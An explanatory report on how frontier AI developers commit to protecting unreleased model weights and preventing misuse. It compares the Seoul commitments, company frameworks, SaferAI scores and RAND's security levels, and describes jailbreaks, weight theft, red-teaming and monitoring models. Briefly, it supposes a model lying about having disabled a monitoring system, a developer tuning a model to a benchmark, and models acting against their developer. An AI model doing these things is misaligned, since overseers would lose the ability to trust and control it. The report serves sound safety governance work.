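# Mitigation commitments in frontier AI safety frameworks: securing unreleased model weights and modifying system behaviour

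## What developers have promised

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which a developer of highly capable AI models explains how it will assess and reduce the severe risks those models could pose, such as help with biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published such frameworks, according to the December 2025 revision of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

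Most of the twelve frameworks followed from one joint promise. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to the UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the companies also agreed to hold back a model altogether if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed that pledge in the same release but said regulation would have to accompany it. California, for example, has since required large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

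### The terms on mitigation

AGORA's archive copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has eight numbered paragraphs. They apply only to "frontier AI", which the signatories define as general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. The commitments on mitigation, meaning any step that lowers a risk, are in paragraphs I to IV.

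Under paragraph I, a company assesses the risks of its models, including before it deploys them, and considers how well its existing mitigations work. Under paragraph II, it sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately mitigated it. It should explain how it chose them and give specific examples, with input from its home government where appropriate.

Paragraph III turns to the mitigations themselves. Each company promises to explain how it will identify and implement measures that keep risks within its thresholds, "such as modifying system behaviours and implementing robust security controls for unreleased model weights". The wording is looser than it looks at first. What a signatory owes under this paragraph is an account of how it will choose and apply its measures. The words "such as" make behaviour changes and weight security examples, so a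 company that relied on some other measure would still be within the text. (In a separate list of current best practices the signatories do affirm that they will invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders, to protect their weights. That is a promise of effort, with no level of protection attached.)

Under the stricter Paragraph IV, a company must set out what it will do if a model's risks reach the thresholds. It may continue developing and deploying the model only if it assesses that the residual risk, the risk left once safeguards are in place, would stay below the thresholds. If no mitigation can keep the risk below them, the signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

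Under these paragraphs, the company sets the risk threshold, chooses how to stay below it, and judges whether it has succeeded. In other industries, these three jobs often fall to different bodies. The remaining paragraphs temper this somewhat. The signatories promise to assign responsibilities internally, to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, and to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks and checking adherence. But the words "if at all" qualify the promise about outsiders, and a company may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. It should then share the detail with trusted actors such as its home government, as appropriate. Companies may also change their approach, provided they publish the change and their reasons.

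### One example: a novice and a biological weapon

Suppose a developer has trained a model with extensive knowledge of biology, and someone with a basic scientific education wants to make a dangerous pathogen.

A model consists of weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weight files and suitable computers can run and alter the model. Most customers of a commercial AI service never hold these files. They send requests over the internet to the developer's machines, which run the model and return an answer. Weights are "unreleased" as long as the developer has not published them, even if millions of people use the model this way every day.

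A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. Several companies define theirs by how much a model could help a novice. In the policies that METR compared, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give. Anthropic's threshold covered significant help to people with, for instance, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Developers test whether a model has crossed such a threshold, for example by comparing what novices achieve with and without it.

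Crossing the line shows what the model could do for the novice without safeguards. How likely the harm is depends on which safeguards the developer adds. It might train the model to refuse questions about pathogens, add a classifier (a separate model that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones), and give only vetted laboratories access to the most sensitive functions. The risk that remains after these measures is called the residual risk. For example, the novice may still find a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to help despite its training, or obtain a copy of the weights.

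Under paragraph IV of the Seoul text, a company compares residual risk with a threshold. In the frameworks they later wrote, most companies set their thresholds in terms of capability, which the text allows, but safeguards of this kind leave the underlying capability unchanged. A model that refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen still has the knowledge, so it stays above a capability threshold however good its safeguards are. In practice, crossing the threshold therefore triggers a duty to apply safeguards. Someone must then judge whether the risk is low enough by a second standard, which companies tend to express in words such as "acceptable" or "sufficiently minimize". What the developer has promised depends mostly on this second standard, which is usually less exact than the threshold.

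### Two routes to the same harm

The novice can get at the model's knowledge by asking harmful questions as an ordinary customer of the developer's service, or by obtaining a stolen copy of the model. The novice is unlikely to steal the copy personally, but might get it from a criminal group, disloyal employee or foreign intelligence service that stole it, or from whoever they passed it on to.

When people use a model through the developer's service, classifiers inspect the traffic, and staff can close accounts and fix a newly discovered jailbreak for every user at once. All of these safeguards run on the developer's own machines, outside the model itself, so a thief who copies the weights gets the model without them.

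Refusal training is a partial exception, because it changes the weights and so remains in any copy. But it offers little protection there. The holder of a copy can train the model further until it stops refusing, or try one jailbreak after another with nobody watching, and the developer cannot recall or update the copy.

In July 2026 Mistral, a French developer that publishes the weights of many of its models, defended itself against a poor safety ranking. It told the news agency AFP that companies using downloadable models decide how to calibrate and deploy them, and can build the safety controls their situation needs (AFP's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*). A responsible business can do this, but a thief who stole a model's weights would have the same freedom and no reason to build any controls.

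Some invented figures show why a developer has to deal with both routes. Suppose that, without safeguards, there is a 10% chance each year that a novice causes a disaster with help from the service, and a 2% chance that one does so with a stolen copy. The developer has promised to keep the total under 1%. It installs filters that remove 99% of the risk from the service, which lowers that risk to 0.1% but leaves the total at about 2.1%. Even perfect filters would leave it at 2%, and perfect protection of the weights with no filters would leave it at 10%. Neither safeguard can make up for the absence of the other, so it makes sense to promise them together.

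A thief can take a model's weights as soon as they exist, but customers can misuse the model only once the developer offers it to them. For a model at the "High" level, OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, requires security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before deployment.

This also explains the word "unreleased" in paragraph III. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, there is nothing left to steal, and anyone can do what a thief could have done with them. The developer has to judge the risk when it decides whether to publish, since it can undo very little afterwards.

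### Who signed, and who has published

The sixteen original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit. Some large developers never signed, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud.

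Twelve of the twenty developers have published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six, 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, had published nothing of the kind.

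That count dates from late 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an advocacy group's graded comparison of nine companies, uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. By then, more than a year after the deadline, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had still not published a framework. The index does not cover the other four companies, so twelve of twenty is the best figure for late 2026, though it could be slightly low.

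Developers have also not fully implemented the frameworks they have published. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic and Meta as having implemented most of what their frameworks describe, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. Anthropic's rating is based on the company's own answer to a survey.

The frameworks differ in how much of the Seoul promise they take up. METR's comparison, as of December 2025, came out as follows.

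| Element | Present in | Missing from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measures against misuse of a deployed model | 12 of 12 | none |
| Security for model weights | 11 of 12 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |

The two mitigations that paragraph III gives only as examples are nearly universal, but the commitment to stop, which the signatories made outright, is less consistently included. Only six companies had conditions for halting both development and deployment: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

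Even that may overstate what developers now promise. METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but METR's *Published company policies* lists five newer versions, starting with 3.0 in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute judges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. In September 2026, six of the Seoul signatories also agreed with the White House on new voluntary principles, centred on internal controls and independent audits (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

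### Promising a measure and promising a result

A developer worried that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon could promise specific measures, such as requiring two employees to approve any copying of the weights and using a classifier to screen every request about pathogens. Alternatively, it could promise to keep the risk at an acceptable level.

An outsider with access can check the first statement in an afternoon by looking for the approvals in the logs. This check cannot establish that anyone is safer, because a developer may do everything on its list and still lose the weights to an attack that nobody foresaw when the list was written. A fixed list may also commit the company to measures that no longer work, since the field changes so quickly.

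The second statement is about the outcome people care about, and it lets the developer replace a weak safeguard with a better one. But it is very hard to tell when a developer has broken it. Take the invented limit of 1% a year again, and suppose the true risk is 10%. There would still be about a one-in-three chance of ten years without a disaster, and the developer would appear to have kept its promise. For rare and severe harms, a clean record is therefore weak evidence. Anyone checking the promise has to estimate the risk from tests of the safeguards and assumptions about attackers, and the estimate usually comes from the company that made the promise.

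The Seoul commitments are mainly of the second form. The signatories promised to stay below thresholds and to explain how they would find the measures to do so. When they signed, Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. The frameworks have so far done this poorly, judging by *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve of them. It concludes that vague commitments make it difficult to predict what a company will decide or to determine afterwards whether it kept its word. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score 54% on the study's scale, three times the current median.

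The definitions at the end of the Seoul text include the line "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". The line does not specify who should be able to make that assessment or from what evidence.

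## How to write a mitigation commitment that can be checked

A commitment is checkable if someone who had no part in writing it can work out, from the text and from evidence they can obtain, whether the developer kept it. The text needs five parts:

- a trigger: the finding or event that makes the duty apply
- a named measure: what the developer will do, at least in kind, such as screening biology questions with a classifier
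- a standard of performance: how well the measure has to work
- evidence: what the developer will produce to show that the measure meets the standard, and for whom
- a consequence: what the developer must do if the measure falls short

Suppose a developer promises to screen requests once its model can help a novice make a pathogen. This promise has a trigger and a measure but no standard, so a filter that caught one dangerous request in ten would satisfy it. If the developer adds a standard but produces no evidence of meeting it, outsiders have to take its word. And if the promise sets no consequence for a failed test, the developer can publish the failure and carry on as before.

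Even one exact term makes a commitment easier to check. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities every three months. A year later, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported that it had finished the latest round three days late, a breach nobody could have found if the policy had only promised to test "regularly". It also reported that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that a tight deadline produced rushed and worse tests. That may well be right, but missing an exact deadline also gave the company a reason to loosen it.

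### What eight developers have written

The table below gives one commitment, or the nearest thing to one, from each of eight developers. Anthropic's comes from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026. The other seven date from 2025, and later revisions may differ. For most of these, the table uses the wording that METR and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quoted in December 2025. A dash means the commitment's wording does not specify that part, though the developer may cover it elsewhere in its framework.

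| Developer | Commitment | Trigger | Measure | Standard | Evidence | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | "Maintain or improve on" current safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | Model can significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons | Classifiers, vetted access, bug bounties, security controls | Classifiers at least as robust as its first ones | Updates in its Risk Reports | Report noteworthy deviations |
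| OpenAI | Deploy a "High" model only once its risks are "sufficiently minimized" | "High" capability | – | "Sufficiently minimized" | – | No deployment |
| Google DeepMind | "Substantially strengthened security is therefore recommended" | A critical capability level | Security for the weights | A level on RAND's scale | – | – |
| Meta | Limit access to a few experts and prevent theft as far as "commercially practicable" | Critical risk | Restricted access, security | As far as feasible and practicable | – | Stop development if mitigation fails |
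| Microsoft | Let tests inform "decisions about appropriate mitigations and deployment" | Risk level from low to critical | – | "Appropriate" | – | – |
| Amazon | "The development team will apply appropriate safeguards" | Tests show a critical capability | – | "Appropriate" | – | – |
| xAI | Keep dishonesty below 1 in 2 on the MASK benchmark | Deployment | – | Below 1 in 2 | Benchmark score | – |
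| NVIDIA | Score risk as "likelihood x severity x observability" | – | – | – | – | – |

(RAND, an American research organisation, ranks protection of weights on a five-step scale, by the strongest attacker it should stop.)

Most of the empty cells are in the evidence and consequence columns. Triggers are common, and so are adjectives in the place of standards.

OpenAI's commitment is the clearest example of promising a result. It has a defined trigger and a firm consequence: the company will not deploy the model until it meets the standard. But "sufficiently minimized" has no meaning apart from the company's own judgement. If OpenAI deploys a "High" model, it has judged the risk sufficiently minimized, so an outsider can disagree with the decision but can hardly show a breach. The rest of the framework helps somewhat, because it lists security controls for "High" models in detail and requires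 independent security audits for them, but it describes safeguards against misuse only as "potential" ones.

Amazon's clause is just as open, but its framework also contains the most specific security measures of any. Over nearly three pages, Amazon names, among other things, the cipher it uses (AES-256 GCM) and the certification level of the service that holds the keys. An auditor could confirm both from the system's settings. But encryption covers only part of the problem, because it protects stored files and the weights must be decrypted for the model to run. An intruder who controls the machines running the model may not need the key.

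Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* commits the company, for a model at the critical level, to restricting access to a small number of experts and protecting against theft insofar as this is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". An auditor can count the people with access. The qualification is harder to check, because if Meta left out an expensive control, an outsider would need its cost estimates and an agreed limit on reasonable cost to judge whether it had broken its commitment. Google DeepMind weakens its commitments through its choice of verbs. It recommends a level of security, and it lists measures against misuse that its response "may include".

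Anthropic's row is the fullest because the company now promises less. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed it not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". In the 2026 version, the company firmly commits to maintaining its existing safeguards. It expects, but does not guarantee, that it will achieve a strong argument that users and thieves will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

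The new version sets a standard of classifiers at least as robust as Anthropic's first generation. Someone could check this by keeping a copy of the old classifiers and running the same attacks on both. However, Anthropic has already reached this level, and attackers will improve. The consequence of departing from the safeguards in a Risk Report, Anthropic's regular published assessment of its models' dangers, is also mild. Anthropic must track and report the change, and should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk.

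### Numbers

xAI's limit on dishonesty, from its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, is the most exact standard in the table. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. MASK first establishes what a model treats as true when nothing pushes it either way, then puts the model under pressure to state something else, and counts how often it does. Anyone with access to the model can run the test and compare the result with one in two.

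A model that lied in 49% of these situations would pass. Even a far stricter limit would provide little evidence about the risk of the severe harm xAI has in mind here, which is people losing control of an AI system. A model that is honest in 99 situations out of 100 may still give a false answer about something critical, such as whether it has disabled a monitoring system. Once a model's release depends on a public benchmark, the developer also has a reason to train for that benchmark, which can raise the score without making the model honest elsewhere.

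The same gap appears in a measure that looks much closer to the harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives a jailbreak success rate below 1% as an example of a measurable standard. A tester could check this by drawing 300 attacks at random from an agreed collection. If they all fail, the true rate for that collection is below 1% with 95% confidence. But an attacker can keep trying after a failure. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The number of attempts the developer allows before closing the account may therefore matter more against a determined attacker than the success rate of each attempt.

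Some developers put numbers on the harm itself. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than a hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Neither company says what probability of such an event it would accept, and no test before release could measure that probability directly.

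So the easy measurements are far removed from the harm, which is itself very hard to measure. To connect the two, a developer needs a risk model, an explicit chain of reasoning from a test result to an estimate of harm, taking into account the number of likely attackers and what each would still have to do. The study scored all twelve frameworks on this connection. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, for explaining how its security levels relate to particular threats, and six frameworks scored 10% or less.

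### When the trigger is in dispute

A number in the trigger can cause a different problem. Anthropic has a threshold for automated research, the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI development. Under version 3.4, one way to reach it is for the company to observe or expect a doubling of the rate of progress, if automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic explains that if a normal year brought a ninefold increase in effective scale (more computing power combined with better algorithms), a year at double the rate would bring something like an 81-fold increase, as much as two normal years.

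In autumn 2026, even this careful definition did not settle whether the trigger had been met. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and estimated that the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The trigger, 2.0, is well inside that interval.

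In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the doubling threshold, judging by what it expected from future models. In its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, the company had said it believed, but was not certain, that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that these statements can both be true, since the prospectus amendment is about the direction of the company's research and the documentation is about a single model.

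Under version 3.4, once a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic must obtain a full external review of any Risk Report that covers the model and has significant redactions. The company revised the threshold's definition in April and again in July 2026, and acknowledged in its list of changes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it increasingly struggled to rule out with confidence that its models had reached an earlier version of the research threshold, and its assessments were more subjective than it liked. It therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. In February 2026 it published the report for Opus 4.6, while maintaining that this model had not crossed the threshold. It is much easier to agree that a model is more capable than the last one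 than to agree that it can transform AI research. A drafter can achieve something similar by making the duty apply whenever the developer cannot show that its model is below the threshold, or by adding a date.

### How the frameworks scored

METR counted eleven policies that cover weight security and twelve that cover measures against misuse, but it did not grade their wording. xAI's policy is one of the eleven, yet *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave its security measures 0% because the company stated only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

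For the study, researchers at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, adapted 65 criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They scored each company on each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment, with 50% for decent information that leaves important gaps. A firm "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". Two researchers split the first round of scoring, and two others checked the results for consistency.

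Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere had the lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Scores for treating risks, the area that covers mitigations, were slightly higher, with a median of 21% across all twelve companies. In that area, Anthropic scored 41%, OpenAI 38%, Microsoft 28%, Google DeepMind 27%, Amazon 23%, Meta 20%, NVIDIA 14% and xAI 5%.

The individual criteria roughly match the five parts of a checkable commitment, and the highest score on each shows where the industry's wording is weakest.

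| What the criterion looks for | Weight security | Safeguards against misuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measures, overall | 74% (Amazon) | 40% (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) |
| Standard in words | 90% (G42) | 75% (OpenAI) |
| Standard in numbers | Only two companies above 0% | None above 10% |
| Proof that measures meet the standard | 50% (Amazon) | 25% (six companies) |
| Outside verification | 25% (Anthropic, OpenAI) | 25% (OpenAI, G42) |

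On the consequence, a clear policy to stop if safeguards fall short, nobody scored above 50%.

A company can be better at naming security measures than at setting a standard for them. OpenAI scored 40% for its measures but only 10% for stating what level of security would be enough. Amazon scored 50% for proof, partly because it uses formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for showing that a system behaves as specified, on some of its security controls. G42 scored 90% for its standard, which says it should be "highly unlikely" that a malicious person or organisation could obtain the weights. That aim is clear and the score is fair on the study's terms, but an auditor would still have to decide what counts as "highly unlikely".

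These scores have limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The researchers read only the frameworks, so a company with good practices but a framework that lacks detail scores badly. They graded whether a process was present and how fully the company described it, so a threshold set far too high could still earn points. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which ranked third. Anthropic ranked first for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, which it has since replaced.

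The study also gives two examples from xAI which show that clear wording does not guarantee conduct. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that normally reports a model's test results, although its framework included a commitment to share those results. An earlier draft of the framework also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capability, and the final version, published in August, no longer had them. The study does not establish why xAI removed them. Outsiders could notice both events only because xAI had written something specific in the framework or its draft.

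### The case for leaving the method open

Anthropic has moved away from specific requirements. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's policy paired capability levels with the mitigations each would require. In 2024 the company replaced many of the details with general standards. By 2026 it had concluded that a list of controls for future models is "overly rigid" and that it is better to specify what a developer should be able to argue about the risk and which attackers the argument should cover.

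One good reason for this is that a fixed list goes out of date as methods improve and attackers adapt. In October 2024 Anthropic described how it might monitor conversations, using a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, to scan for anything suspicious and a stronger one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to examine it more closely. These plans were expressly non-binding. If they had been binding, Anthropic would now have to either monitor with models that are several generations old or breach its policy by using better ones.

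Detail can also help attackers and competitors. An attacker can learn from a precise account of the filters what to get around, and publishing evidence raises a similar concern. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report on its research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that explaining what drove the speed-up would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement). He also acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive, which is a weaker reason from the public's point of view and hard to separate from the first.

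Developers also have some legal incentive to be vague, which they mention less. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, although according to the study, what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A company that writes "appropriate safeguards" has much less to fear from such a law than one that writes down a number. Regulators could remove this incentive by setting a minimum level of detail, as the EU's Code of Practice does for triggers by requiring signatories to define measurable levels of risk.

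The arguments about rigidity and secrecy are strongest against commitments that specify a method, and much weaker against commitments that specify how well the method must work and how the developer will show it. A developer that promises its safeguards will withstand a certain test can still change its filters every week. It can also report that forty specialists failed to get past the filters in a month without revealing how the filters work. A failed test is more sensitive because it may point to an unrepaired weakness, but the developer can give that result to a regulator or an outside reviewer at once and publish it after the repair.

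Developers have already published more detail than the secrecy argument would suggest. In the same 2024 plans, Anthropic said staff would get temporary access to model weights and would need a hardware key, a stated justification and an employee's approval. It also disclosed that it would plant fake weights as bait for intruders. Presumably the company thought these controls would work even on attackers who knew about them.

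One of Anthropic's goals has roughly the form that critics of vague commitments ask for. In February 2026 the company set out to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers that would match or exceed everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* sets a deadline of 1 January 2027 and requires a report comparing the two sets of findings as evidence. The goal did not specify the method, which the company regarded as an unsolved research problem. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bounties it had run between April and September, and recorded the goal as complete on 6 October.

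This is a real improvement on a promise to "invest in red-teaming" (attacking one's own system to find its faults), but it still has two weaknesses. Anthropic made the comparison itself, and it describes its roadmap goals as "not hard commitments", so missing the deadline would have had few consequences beyond embarrassment. The goal also concerns finding jailbreaks, and a company could become very good at that while its classifiers stayed easy to break.

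For some risks, nobody yet knows how to write a good standard. The study's lowest scores on mitigation, with a median of 6%, were for showing that a model will not itself act against its developer's wishes. Anthropic addresses this risk with a long written argument. The contents pages of its August *Risk Report* (2026) list eight main claims on the subject, including that catastrophic harm from one kind of hidden fault is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". An expert can dispute such a claim, but there is no pass-or-fail test for it. For this kind of risk, it seems reasonable to specify the evidence and the reviewers now and leave the standard until someone can write one. The case for postponing the standard is much weaker for filters and weight security, because testers can attack both and count the results.

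A developer can also change a commitment after publishing it. *responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum about Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, points out that the company could always revise its policy, even though earlier versions gave many readers the impression that it had bound itself. A developer can limit this by promising notice, for example by committing not to apply a weaker standard to any model it has already trained. Anthropic now publishes each new version, with a list of changes, on or before the day it takes effect. This lets readers see what changed but does not guarantee them time to object.

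### One clause rewritten

Amazon commits that when tests show a model has crossed a critical capability threshold, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards". This clause is short and typical, so it is a fair one to rewrite. For a biological threshold, a checkable version might read as follows, with all figures invented.

> We will run a trial in which novices plan a set of laboratory tasks. If novices using the model without safeguards succeed at least twice as often as novices using only a search engine, or if we have not finished the trial, we will screen all biology requests and answers before we release the model to the public. Twenty outside specialists, chosen by a body independent of us, will spend 1,000 hours in total trying to defeat the screening. It passes if none of them finds a method that gets usable answers to more than two of twenty test questions that we have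 not seen. We will publish the specialists' report within 30 days of release, mark every omission, and give the full text to the national AI security institute. If the screening fails, we will not release the model until the screening passes a new test. If anyone finds such a method after release, we will block it within 72 hours or stop answering biology questions from customers we have not vetted.

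The developer can still choose, retrain or replace its classifiers, but it can no longer decide afterwards what "appropriate" meant. An unfinished trial counts as a positive result, so the developer gains nothing by delaying it. Because the testers keep the questions to themselves, the developer cannot tune the screening to them.

The clause would cost money, and a failed test could delay a release by weeks, which a company in a close race may find hard to accept. Still, in November 2026 Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to strengthen the protection of its weights, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Its leaders chose that delay at the time, whereas the rewritten clause would oblige them to make it.

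A commitment to prevent theft of model weights can take the same form. An outside team could be given an ordinary employee's access and six weeks to copy out a decoy file the size of the weights without setting off an alarm. The developer would choose its own defences, and the report would record whether the team got the file out.

Suppose specialists find working jailbreaks at a steady average rate. If a system passes the biology test because they find none in 1,000 hours, then with 95% confidence they need more than about 330 hours on average to find one, which is roughly two months of full-time work for one person. A novice would presumably need longer, unless someone more skilled shared a method with them. A well-funded group with ten specialists might find one in a week, so a developer worried about such groups would have to set a much longer test.

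## How to choose the level of protection for model weights

Before a developer can write a standard for protecting model weights, it has to decide which thieves the protection must stop. To decide, it needs to know what a thief could do with the model, who would want to do it, and what resources those people have. The decoy test imitates one kind of thief, an employee with a login and six weeks to work. A foreign intelligence service would have more time, more staff and tools that the defenders have never seen.

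### From the model to the attacker

Stealing a model saves the thief nearly all the cost of making one. When RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), so $5 would have bought about 750,000 words of answers. The thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

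Safeguards do little to restrain someone who has stolen a model's weights, so Anthropic committed in its 2025 policy to testing models without their safety training. It also committed to leaving a margin in case a thief improved a stolen model in the months after the test.

Who would want a model depends on what it can do. A model that helps novices make a known pathogen is most useful to people who could not make one otherwise, and of little use to a state with its own weapons programme. A model that can do AI research is of no use to a novice, but a government or rival company with large data centres could use it to build a stronger model.

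The advantage of stealing weights also shrinks over time. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, a model that took $100 million of computing to train could be matched for about $4 million three years later. Protecting the weights therefore only delays others from getting a comparable model, and the delay is shorter for a state that could soon train its own than for a small group that could not.

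RAND sorts attacks into five classes by the funding, skill, staff and existing access behind them. It classifies operations rather than organisations, so the same intelligence agency can fall in the fourth class for a routine operation and in the fifth when its government makes the theft a top priority. A developer therefore has to estimate how much each attacker would want the particular model it is protecting.

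A thief may also pass the stolen weights on to people who could not have stolen them. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered. The protection has to stop the strongest attacker who would misuse the model or let it spread.

### RAND's five levels

RAND defines each of its security levels by the class of attack the level should defeat. It interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins, and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. It then drew up a benchmark for each level, listing the measures it considers the minimum. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

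| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds | Prospects in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multifactor login | Standard products suffice |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, every copy monitored | Industry best practice, applied everywhere |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, insiders | Access only through narrow software interfaces, two independent layers of security | Experts differed on details |
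| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers | A key technology was not ready |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers | "Currently not possible" |

A promise to reach "level 3" can therefore mean either that criminal gangs will usually fail to steal the weights or that the developer will carry out the benchmark measures. Carrying out the measures does not guarantee that the gangs will usually fail, and RAND says explicitly that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

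The experts also largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the top two. Some thought that the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted on a few tens at most, and others thought that limiting access this much was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Some experts could therefore think that a company had fallen short of a level 4 commitment even if it had implemented everything on RAND's list.

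Even a level that works as intended leaves some risk, because RAND defines each level as "likely" to stop "most" attacks of a given class. If a developer's defences would defeat 95% of standard state operations, and ten such operations target it in a year, there is about a 40% chance that at least one succeeds, assuming the attempts are independent. Ten may be plausible for a company with a famous model, since RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred operations of this class a year across all their targets.

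What developers can feasibly do to protect weights has changed since 2024, though less at the highest security levels than at lower ones. The technology missing for level 4 was confidential computing, in which hardware protects data even while a processor is working on it. It was not ready for production in mid-2024, though RAND's experts expected it to be usable for weights in the near term. Level 3 now looks like an ordinary, though large, project. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, lists controls designed for developers to adopt within six to 12 months.

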